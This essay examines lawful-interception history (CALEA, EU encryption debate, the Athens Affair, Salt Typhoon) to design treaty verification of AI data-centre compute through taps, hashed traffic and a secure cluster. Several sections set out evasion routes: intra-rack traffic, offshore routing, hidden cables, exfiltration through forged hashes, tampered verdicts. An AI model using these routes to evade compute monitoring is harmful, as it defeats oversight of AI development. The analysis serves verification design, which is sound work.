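CALEA has a limited rule for a similar problem. When a mobile subscriber moves to another provider's network and the first carrier loses access to the calls, that carrier must make sure the government can find out which provider now has access to them. Police still have to approach the new provider.

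### Paths without a capture point

In a mobile network, interception misses traffic that does not pass through any of the functions where ETSI's architecture places capture points. For example, two machines on the same private network can exchange data without going through a carrier.

New services create unintended gaps in interception, as push-to-talk did in the early 2000s. CALEA lets a carrier launch a service before an interception standard for it exists. The European Commission thinks 5G has a similar problem because its designers gave too little thought to lawful access.

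Intelligence agencies also leave some paths untapped when they choose which bearers to process, but they know which ones they have left out. Police who rely on a carrier's capture points may have no record of a path those points miss.

### The EU's roadmap and the dispute over encryption

The Commission published its roadmap in June 2025 in response to complaints that police were losing access to evidence. The roadmap covers interception, stored data, encryption and searches of seized devices. The Commission also promised a separate technology roadmap on encryption by mid-2026.

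An expert group of up to 15 people is helping to prepare that second document. The European Commission's *Informal Commission Expert Group for a Technology Roadmap on Encryption* sets out the group's task, which is to list technical options, assess whether each would help police without undermining cybersecurity or fundamental rights, and make recommendations on those that would. The group also has to consider attacks by sophisticated states.

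The work soon fell behind schedule. The group first met in December 2025, and by January results were no longer expected until the last quarter of 2026, according to the Council of the European Union's note *Access to data for effective law enforcement* (2026). The note kept the 2027 date for cross-border interception but gave no firm date for dealing with uncooperative providers.

Ireland backed the Commission's plans in the programme for its Council presidency in the second half of 2026, according to CENTR's *EU Policy Update June 2026* (2026). The Swedish Delegation's *Non-paper on Lawful Access to Data for Law Enforcement* (2026) goes further and calls for an EU law based on "lawful access by design". This would require service providers, including messaging apps, to supply readable content and metadata when a court authorizes it.

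#### The police case

Metadata can show that two suspects talked, but often not what they planned. The Commission's main example is EncroChat, an encrypted phone network popular with organized crime. In 2020 French and Dutch investigators gained access to it and read millions of messages as criminals sent them. By the Commission's account, the operation led to 6,558 arrests, and British police used the messages to prevent more than 200 murders.

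Police cannot easily repeat that success. After they broke up several criminal networks, many groups went back to ordinary encrypted apps, which millions of innocent people also use. Between 60% and 80% of messaging apps have end-to-end encryption, according to the Commission.

Investigators can sometimes break into a suspect's phone instead, but the tools are expensive and work in few cases. The tools often exploit security flaws, so police have a reason to want those flaws left unfixed. A controlled method of access might therefore do less harm than a growing trade in hacking tools. Sweden also argues that privacy is not an absolute right, and that elected lawmakers and then the courts should decide how to balance it against protecting victims.

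#### The cryptographers' reply

In *Keys Under Doormats* (2015), Abelson, Anderson, Bellovin and colleagues, a group of 15 computer security specialists, gave three main technical reasons against guaranteed access for governments:

1. Many systems delete the key to each conversation after use, so that a thief who breaks in later cannot read old messages. Guaranteed access would require someone to keep the keys or a way of recovering them.
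2. An access mechanism makes a system more complicated, and engineers already struggle to secure the systems they have.
3. Whoever holds the means of access becomes an attractive target, because one break-in could expose a very large number of people.

They also asked which governments would get access. An app company works in many countries, and the same mechanism can carry out orders from a Swedish court or from a government that jails its critics.

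Security specialists repeated these arguments in response to the EU's plans in an open letter, EDRi's *Academics technologists and other experts call for a key role* (2025), which warned that the plans put fundamental rights and collective cybersecurity at risk. The digital rights group's accompanying article, *Technical experts call on Virkkunen for a seat on the table*, describes a scientific consensus that police access to end-to-end encrypted messages always creates weaknesses that others can exploit.

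Austria's national computer emergency team, CERT.at (2025), found the police experts' report behind the roadmap well argued, but thought it offered the hope of a "magic bullet" rather than a concrete solution. Nearly 600 scientists signed a letter opposing a separate EU plan to scan private messages, according to *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (Breyer, 2026).

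#### What they disagree about

The Commission and Sweden both want access to end-to-end encrypted messages without weakening encryption for everyone. Their critics reply that any such access is itself a weakness, however carefully a court controls its use. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether access can be designed safely.

Supporters of access can reasonably object to ruling out every design before the expert group has examined the options, and can point out that society has accepted some risk from telephone interception for decades. Cryptographers can reply that they have studied such proposals since the 1990s, and that anyone who believes they have a safe design should publish it for others to attack. Neither the Commission's roadmap nor the Swedish paper contains such a design.

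Better wiretap statistics would help but would not settle the matter, because even an exact count of failed investigations would have to be weighed against the harm from an access mechanism that nobody has built yet.

### Keys that an AI operator can keep

The cryptographers' objections mostly concern keys that the service provider never has. But when a customer talks to a chatbot, the AI operator is at one end of the connection, so it holds the session key, a temporary key for that connection. A treaty could require the operator to keep session keys for as long as it stores the traffic. Carriers could not have done this with keys that existed only on their users' phones.

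The keys would take up little space, about 2.8 GB a day for 32-byte keys at 1,000 new connections per second. The operator could also send the verifier a hash of each key when the connection starts, which would prevent the operator from substituting a different key during a later check.

Keeping keys makes traffic somewhat less secure, as *Keys Under Doormats* warned. A month of keys would fit on a laptop, and a spy who had recorded the encrypted traffic could read it by stealing them. Cankaya and colleagues' gateway largely avoids this risk because any keys the operator must keep for it protect only traffic inside the building, which a spy on the public internet could not have recorded.

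The operator has no key to files that customers encrypt before uploading, and may have no key to the traffic of a firm that rents machines from it. CALEA's rule would excuse the operator from decrypting either, but the same exemption in a treaty would leave a large gap in verification. In 2025, 28% of American wiretaps included messages that could not be read. If a verifier could not open the same share of records, it could not rule out that all the unopened records were false.

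The treaty could count an unreadable record as a failed check, and operators could then require their tenants to hand over keys when challenged. Sweden's paper suggests considering something similar for police access, with duties for data centres and hosting companies to cooperate and to verify their customers' identities. Some tenants would refuse such terms, so the treaty might need to set aside some chips for private work, too few to break its main rules.

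### Work that moves inside the rack

Most messages left the regulated telephone services legally, because people preferred apps. Taps on the links between racks could lose their value in a similar way, as more traffic stays inside each rack. Chip makers are building larger racks because chips work faster together over short copper links, which are also the hardest links to tap.

Suppose a job runs on 576 chips, and each chip sends the same amount of data to every other. About 88% of this traffic would travel between racks if each rack held 72 chips, and none would if one rack held all 576. Real jobs keep their heaviest traffic inside a rack where they can, so the share travelling between 72-chip racks would be lower than 88%.

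A treaty that covered only "optical links between racks" would therefore cover less of the work with each new generation of hardware. An exemption for private networks, like CALEA's, would be even worse because it would leave out everything inside the building. A safer rule would apply to any connected group of chips above a set computing capacity, whatever kind of cable joins them. A rack above the limit would count as unmonitored until its manufacturer supplied a tap that both sides had inspected.

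### Work sent to another country

An AI operator could receive customers' requests at a monitored site and pass them to chips in a country outside the treaty. The gateway would hash the traffic between the two sites, but the verifier could not check what the foreign chips had done with it.

CALEA's rule for mobile subscribers suggests a partial remedy. A treaty could require the operator to name the site that received each job, and the verifier would count work at an untapped site as unchecked. If the share of unchecked work grew, the parties would at least know which sites to negotiate over. The rule would not reveal jobs that ran entirely abroad, which only wider treaty membership or control over chip sales could address.

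### Inspecting cables and reporting changes

A tap cannot detect traffic on a cable that bypasses it, and a verifier's test requests can reveal an untapped path only if that path carries public traffic. Inspectors therefore have to compare the building's cables, ports and wireless equipment with the operator's declared plan, and seal the ports that should not be in use.

Inspectors see the building only as it is on the day they visit. Suppose they have a 1-in-30 chance of visiting on any given day, and a 50% chance of finding a hidden link on each visit. The link would have a 22% chance of going undetected for 90 days, or 5% if inspectors always found it when they visited. But even perfect inspectors would rarely catch a link that existed for only an hour, so seals and cameras have to cover the time between visits.

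Data-centre networks also change for legitimate reasons, such as when technicians replace faulty cables or add machines. Unless operators had to report these changes, they could explain any unlisted cable as routine maintenance. If the treaty required advance notice, an unlisted cable would itself be a breach, and the verifier would not have to prove that it had carried forbidden data.

British law contains a similar duty. The Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024 allows a minister to require certain operators to give notice before making changes that could reduce their ability to carry out warrants. The notice gives the government time to respond but does not in itself stop the change.

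For a treaty, notice alone would be too weak, because an operator could announce an untapped link and start using it the next day. The rule that new chips can't be connected until a tap test succeeds should apply to new links too. Emergency repairs would need an exception, or a broken cable could idle thousands of chips while the operator waited. The operator could immediately replace a part with an identical one, report it within a day, and keep the old part for inspectors to examine.

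Operators may not want to give a rival state detailed plans of their networks. They could keep the plans on site and send the verifier a hash of each new version before changing the network. Inspectors could then check that the plan they received on arrival matched the hash sent earlier.

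## Intruders in interception systems

An intruder who takes control of an interception system gets a copy of other people's communications. In 2000, the IETF gave this risk as one reason to keep wiretapping out of its standards. It argued that someone has to guard the access point and that the added complexity makes the whole system harder to secure. It took no moral position on wiretapping, but it wanted anyone who built such functions to describe them openly so that outsiders could look for flaws.

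### A hundred phones in Athens

In early 2003 the mobile operator Vodafone Greece upgraded the software on its switches. *The Athens Affair* (Prevelakis and Spinellis, 2007) uses parliamentary testimony, technical documents and interviews to reconstruct what followed. Ericsson, which made the switches, supplied interception software in two parts. One ran inside the switch, copying calls and sending the copies to police lines. The other was an optional management system where the operator's staff entered each court order. Vodafone had not bought the interception option and had no management system, but the upgrade installed the copying software.

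In August 2004, days before the Olympic Games opened in Athens, someone put rogue software into three of the switches. The software started the dormant copying function directly and tapped about 100 phones, including those of the prime minister, the ministers of defence, foreign affairs and justice, the mayor of Athens and several activists. The copied calls went to 14 mobile phones that the intruders had registered over the summer. Nobody has found any recordings or identified the intruders.

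The taps went unnoticed for more than five months. On 24 January 2005 the intruders updated their software, which stopped some text messages from getting through. A switch automatically reported the failures, and Vodafone asked Ericsson to find the cause. Ericsson told Vodafone about the rogue software on 4 March.

### Why audits found nothing

When an operator has both parts of Ericsson's product, an auditor can compare the court orders in the management system with the taps active in the switch. A tap without an order is a strong sign of abuse. Vodafone had no management system, so it had no list of orders to compare. The rogue software also kept the phone numbers it was tapping out of the switch's official register of taps. An auditor who checked the register would have found it empty, as Vodafone expected it to be.

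Other routine checks failed because they ran on the compromised switch. Engineers could list the active programs, but the rogue software removed itself from the list. They could also check whether anyone had altered the switch's code, but Prevelakis and Spinellis suspect that the intruders falsified the result. The software could also suspend the log of commands while the intruders worked.

Ericsson's investigators found the software in snapshots of the switch's memory, which they examined on other machines. The switches saved these snapshots regularly, so the evidence had existed long before the text messages failed, but until then nobody had a reason to look at it.

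Much of the other evidence disappeared:

- **Command logs.** The switches kept them for only five days, because billing data took priority on the disks.
- **Rogue code.** A routine upgrade on 11 February erased it from one switch before anyone knew it was there.
- **Login records.** In July 2005, during the investigation, Vodafone upgraded two of the three servers that staff used to reach the switches. This wiped the records, and there were no backups.
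- **Visitor books.** Vodafone destroyed them when their six-month retention period ended. According to a state report, the last person to access the exchange before the text messages failed had a visitor's badge.

Vodafone isolated the rogue code on 7 March, and its chief executive ordered its removal the next day. Prevelakis and Spinellis argue that this almost certainly warned the intruders and deprived the police of a chance to locate their phones. But their timeline shows no calls from those phones after 4 March, the day Ericsson reported finding the code, so the intruders may have learned of the discovery some other way.

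Blaze (2007), in *Debugging the Greek cellphone scandal*, saw the case as proof of a danger that security researchers had been describing since at least 1998. I think that is mostly right, although the intruders knew Ericsson's switches so well that they might have managed to write their own copying software. The dormant function, which Vodafone had no use for, saved them that work.

### What officials have confirmed about Salt Typhoon

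Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed hacking group, broke into American telephone and internet companies. In a joint statement of 13 November 2024, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, said the hackers had stolen customers' call records and compromised the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics. They said the hackers had also copied information that was subject to court-ordered requests from law enforcement.

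In December 2024 officials said that at least eight American carriers had been affected, and a White House official then confirmed a ninth (Tucker, 2024). *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) lists AT&T, Verizon and Lumen among the victims, and SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026) adds Viasat, Charter and Windstream. T-Mobile caught its intruders early. Its security chief and three colleagues went to a data centre near Seattle and cut the compromised system's cable.

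The FBI has counted more than 200 American organizations and 80 countries as targets, so its figures are not comparable with the nine carriers.

#### How the hackers reached the wiretap systems

A senior FBI official told reporters that the hackers got into systems that carriers maintain under CALEA, but did not necessarily enter the networks through them (Nextgov/FCW, *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say*, 2024). At two victims, investigators found that the hackers had explored other parts of the network before moving to the CALEA system and the devices around it. Gallagher cites former officials who said that the hackers also used SS7, an old protocol that telephone networks use to exchange instructions, for early reconnaissance but not to break in.

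Two other accounts are less certain. The FCC's *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems from Cybersecurity Threats* (2025) cites an October 2024 *Wall Street Journal* report that the hackers might have spent months inside the infrastructure that carriers use for wiretap requests. In letters to three carriers, quoted on the law firm blog Alston Privacy, a House committee said only that the hackers had "potentially accessed" information about court-authorized wiretaps. But at a hearing in December 2025, Senator Cantwell said that the hackers had exploited the wiretapping system itself (*Senator Cantwell Opening Statement and Q&A*, 2025).

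It is unclear whether the hackers used that system to listen to calls. According to Axios' *Telcos struggle to boot Chinese hackers from networks* (2024), an FBI official said that the hackers had collected call records broadly, mostly from people around Washington, but had sought the calls and texts of only a few chosen people. The joint statement does not connect those calls to the CALEA systems. The hackers may have used a carrier's capture points, as the intruders in Athens did, or some other equipment.

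The copied court-order information could be valuable without any calls. It might show a foreign government which of its agents the FBI is watching.

#### Where matters stand in late 2026

Nobody has publicly shown that the hackers are gone. In early 2026 Senator Maria Cantwell cited reports that they were probably still inside American networks, and wanted to question the heads of AT&T and Verizon (Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Demands AT&T, Verizon CEOs Come Clean on Salt Typhoon Hacks*). Expelling them would not recover the stolen data, which an FBI official expected China to keep "in perpetuity" for later use (Nextgov/FCW's *Chinese telecom hackers likely holding stolen data ‘in perpetuity’ for later attempts*, 2026).

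In August 2026 a House investigation found that three Chinese state-owned telecom firms still had equipment, data-centre space and network connections in the United States, despite earlier crackdowns. One firm's network appeared in routes to Salt Typhoon's servers, according to *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The hackers' traffic could have crossed that network, but this is weak evidence that the firm took part in the hacking.

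In November Gallagher revealed that a report for the government had warned in June 2022 of "major structural vulnerabilities" in American telephone networks. The cybersecurity agency had kept the report secret for four years. Senator Ron Wyden argued that publishing it would have given Congress time to require security standards before the break-ins. He may be right, but Congress has still not passed such standards two years after the break-ins became public.

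### A breach at the receiving end

Agencies can lose interception data too. On 17 February 2026 the FBI began investigating unusual activity in a system that stored metadata from its surveillance. The breach exposed the phone numbers of people under surveillance, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Suspected Chinese breach of FBI system exposed surveillance targets’ phone numbers* (2026). *The Wall Street Journal* reported a suspected Chinese link, which Nextgov/FCW could not confirm. The intruders got past the FBI's defences by using the infrastructure of a vendor to a commercial internet provider, according to a notice to Congress described in Insurance Journal's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a ‘Major Incident’* (2026).

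| | Athens | Salt Typhoon | FBI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the intruders got in | Unknown, possibly with inside help | Through other parts of the network at two carriers | Through a third party |
| What they reached | The copying function in the switches | CALEA systems and the devices around them | Stored surveillance metadata |
| What they gained there | Live calls from about 100 phones | Probably the court-order information; any use for live calls is unconfirmed | Targets' phone numbers |

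Public evidence does not show that the intruders first got in through an interception system in any of the three cases. Athens is the only case in which they are known to have used the interception function to eavesdrop. The IETF's warning about complexity is therefore harder to test than its warning about access points, which all three cases support.

### The FCC's ruling and its reversal

On 15 January 2025 the FCC ruled that section 105 of CALEA, which requires a carrier's employee to activate each interception, also obliges carriers to keep intruders out. The FCC reasoned that if a carrier must ensure that interception happens only with authorization, it must prevent all unauthorized interception. Earlier versions of the bill limited the duty to court-ordered or otherwise lawful interceptions, but Congress removed that limit.

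The FCC thought carriers were unlikely to meet this duty without basic company-wide precautions, such as changing default passwords, requiring two-factor authentication and fixing known flaws. Even a well-protected switch is vulnerable if an intruder can reach it from the billing department's computers. The FCC also proposed requiring a much wider group of companies, including broadcasters, to certify every year that they had a security plan.

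The ruling took effect immediately, five days before a new president took office. Three industry associations asked the FCC to withdraw it. On 20 November 2025 the FCC withdrew the ruling by two votes to one and also dropped the proposed rules.

The FCC's new majority rescinded the ruling partly because it read section 105 as covering only a carrier's switching premises, not the whole company. It also argued that the section does not cover stored data, because courts have generally taken "interception" to mean acquiring a message while it is being sent, and that the FCC can enforce CALEA only through rules, which it had not written. The majority also considered the duty too vague to help, because it applied equally to every carrier and did not specify which weaknesses to fix first. It preferred voluntary cooperation, under which some carriers had sped up repairs, reviewed who could log in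 and closed unnecessary outgoing connections. The carriers welcomed the decision in USTelecom's *Joint Statement on FCC Rescinding Declaratory Ruling on CALEA* (2025), saying it let them adapt quickly to new threats.

Commissioner Anna Gomez dissented. She argued that voluntary cooperation had not prevented Salt Typhoon, and that without a standard, nobody could judge after the next attack which precautions a carrier should have taken. If the duty was too vague, the FCC could have clarified it through public consultation, which she had proposed and the majority had declined.

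The majority's point about the words "switching premises" seems strong to me. But the January ruling better fits what investigators found, since at two carriers the hackers reached the CALEA systems from elsewhere in the network. In an October 2025 draft of the reversal, the FCC also acknowledged that the attacks had exploited publicly known flaws and other avoidable weaknesses, which basic precautions address. So the law may well be too narrow to require precautions that would have helped. Under the majority's reading, the law may not even protect a carrier's stored records of court orders.

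### What an intruder would gain from a treaty tap

A criminal group, a third country or one of the treaty's own parties could break into an AI data centre. The damage would depend heavily on which part of the system the intruder reached.

| Part of the system | What an intruder could read | What an intruder could falsify |
|---|---|---|
| Stream of hashes | When the site is busy, and roughly how busy | Nothing, without a tap's signing key |
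| Inside the tap | Passing traffic in readable form | Hashes, so that an honest operator appears to cheat |
| Stored originals | Customers' conversations | Records, but they would no longer match their hashes |
| Stored session keys | Encrypted traffic that the intruder had already recorded | Little |
| Secure cluster | Models, code and data | Verdicts |

#### The hashes

Stolen hashes are nearly useless to a thief if each covers enough text to prevent guessing. But an intruder inside the tap could replace the hashes with encrypted stolen text, which looks just as random. If nobody checked the hashes, a compromised tap on a full 100 Gb/s link could send out about 13 MB of stolen text per second.

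The operator's own check of the hashes guards against this, and even a partial check would be effective. If the operator recomputed one hash in 1,000, chosen at random, an intruder would get an average of about 1,000 false hashes through before one was caught, however slowly it worked. At 32 bytes each, they would total 32 kilobytes, about as much text as a long article.

That limit protects conversations well enough but not encryption keys, since a single false hash can carry a 32-byte key. The tap should therefore never handle keys that protect anything else. The operator would also have to compare the traffic entering a gateway with the traffic leaving it for the internet, or an intruder could hide stolen data in the outgoing traffic instead.

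#### The originals and the keys

The archive of originals would be a much better target, and it would exist in that form because of the treaty. An intruder who could send out 10 Gb/s unnoticed would need almost five years to steal one month of a large chatbot site's archive, which is 194 petabytes. Storing only token numbers would save the operator space, but it would also cut the time for the same theft to 29 days.

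Few spies would need the whole archive. Salt Typhoon collected call records widely and then chose a few people to listen to, and an intruder in the archive could do the same if the operator had indexed it by customer. An index by hash alone would be enough for random challenges. Directed challenges about a particular customer would need another way to find the records, which is a further reason to keep directed challenges rare.

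The operator could also encrypt each record separately and keep the keys on another machine, which releases a key only when its record is challenged. An intruder would then have to break into both systems. Session keys need similar protection, because an intruder could steal a month's worth in about a minute at 10 Gb/s.

#### The secure cluster

The cluster would hold the most valuable material, but its output can be tiny. If it returned only "pass" or "fail" for each of 3,200 challenges a month, an intruder who controlled every answer could send out 400 bytes a month. Sending out a one-terabyte model at that rate would take about 200 million years. The cluster would have to release its answers on a fixed schedule so that their timing could not carry extra information.

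This protection fails if somebody can carry a disk out of the room, so guards and searches matter more than network security. An intruder could also do harm without stealing anything, by making the cluster pass a false record or fail an accurate one. The two sides' separate computers would make this harder, because the intruder would have to compromise both in the same way.

#### The list of suspicions

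Unlike random challenges, a verifier's directed challenges reveal something about what it suspects. An operator that could read the verifier's planned requests would learn which jobs to hide, just as phone numbers stolen from the FBI might warn a spy. The independent panel that approves these requests would hold the same information. The verifier and the panel would both need protection as strong as the data centre's, even though neither would have any chips to inspect.

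### Remedies and what they leave open

The next table compares three remedies for the failures in Athens and at the American carriers.

| Failure | Independent logs | Minimal functions | Watching the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athens: unused copying software | No help until someone uses it | Remove it | Could show copied calls leaving |
| Athens: false reports from the switch | A separate computer keeps its own record | Leave less to falsify | Could contradict the reports |
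| Athens: lost evidence | Each side keeps a copy | No help | Only if someone saves the output |
| Salt Typhoon: movement through the network | Could show the movement, perhaps too late | Close unneeded connections | Could catch large transfers |
| Salt Typhoon: copied court-order information | Could show who read it | Store less | Little help, because lists are small |

**Minimal functions** would probably have been the most effective safeguard in Athens. A treaty tap should have no function for sending out readable traffic, even one that is switched off. But Cankaya's cost estimate is based on programmable chips, and someone who can load a new program onto such a chip could turn the tap into a recorder. Ericsson's switches accepted changes while running so that phone service never had to stop. A treaty tap doesn't need this, because engineers could move its traffic to a spare and then update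 it with both sides present. A circuit hidden during manufacture would still be a danger, which is why the design does not depend on trusting the processor.

**Independent logs** are useful only if they last long enough and someone reads them. In Athens, the rogue software was discovered seven months after it was installed, but the command logs were kept for only five days. Records of visitors and of changes to a tap take up so little space that both sides could keep them for the life of the treaty. Automatic deletion should stop as soon as an investigation begins. To make sure the evidence is read, the parties could regularly choose a gateway at random and compare its memory with the approved program. They would have to do this inside the secure cluster, because the memory might contain customers' data.

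**Watching the output** is much easier for a treaty tap than for a telephone switch. Prevelakis and Spinellis suggested looking for calls to the intruders' phones that coincided with calls on the tapped phones, but a switch handles a huge number of legitimate calls. A tap that should send out only hashes gives an observer far less to sort through. The observer would still miss data that left by a hidden radio or another cable.

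These remedies work best for the tap. The archive, its index and the keys would stay on the operator's computers, where an intruder might reach them from ordinary office systems, as at the two carriers. A treaty that required security only for the tap would repeat the gap in section 105. The treaty should require security for every system that holds originals or keys. It should also specify tests operators must pass, since a general duty to be secure would risk a dispute like the one the FCC had.

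#### Responding to a break-in

Vodafone removed the rogue software quickly and may have lost its chance to identify the intruders. T-Mobile also acted quickly and largely avoided a wider breach. For an AI data centre, I think stopping the theft should usually come before identifying the intruders, because a stolen model cannot be recovered. Spare gateways would make this choice easier, because the operator could disconnect a suspect gateway, move its traffic to a spare, and seal the old one with its memory intact until experts from both sides could examine it.

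The taps might also help operators catch thieves. If someone sent stolen data out through a gateway at 10 Gb/s, it would make up about 1.6% of the site's traffic. In that case, 3,200 random challenges would almost certainly hit some of it, though they would almost certainly miss a single stolen conversation.

But the challenge would show only that no declared job explained the traffic, so the theft would look like cheating by the operator. Prevelakis and Spinellis warned that blaming operators for break-ins encourages them to hide the next one. A treaty that counted every break-in as a violation would have the same effect, while one that always excused break-ins would let a cheating operator blame hackers. A reasonable compromise would be to give more credit to an operator that reports a break-in before the verifier challenges the traffic, and to investigate any operator that reports break-ins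 unusually often.
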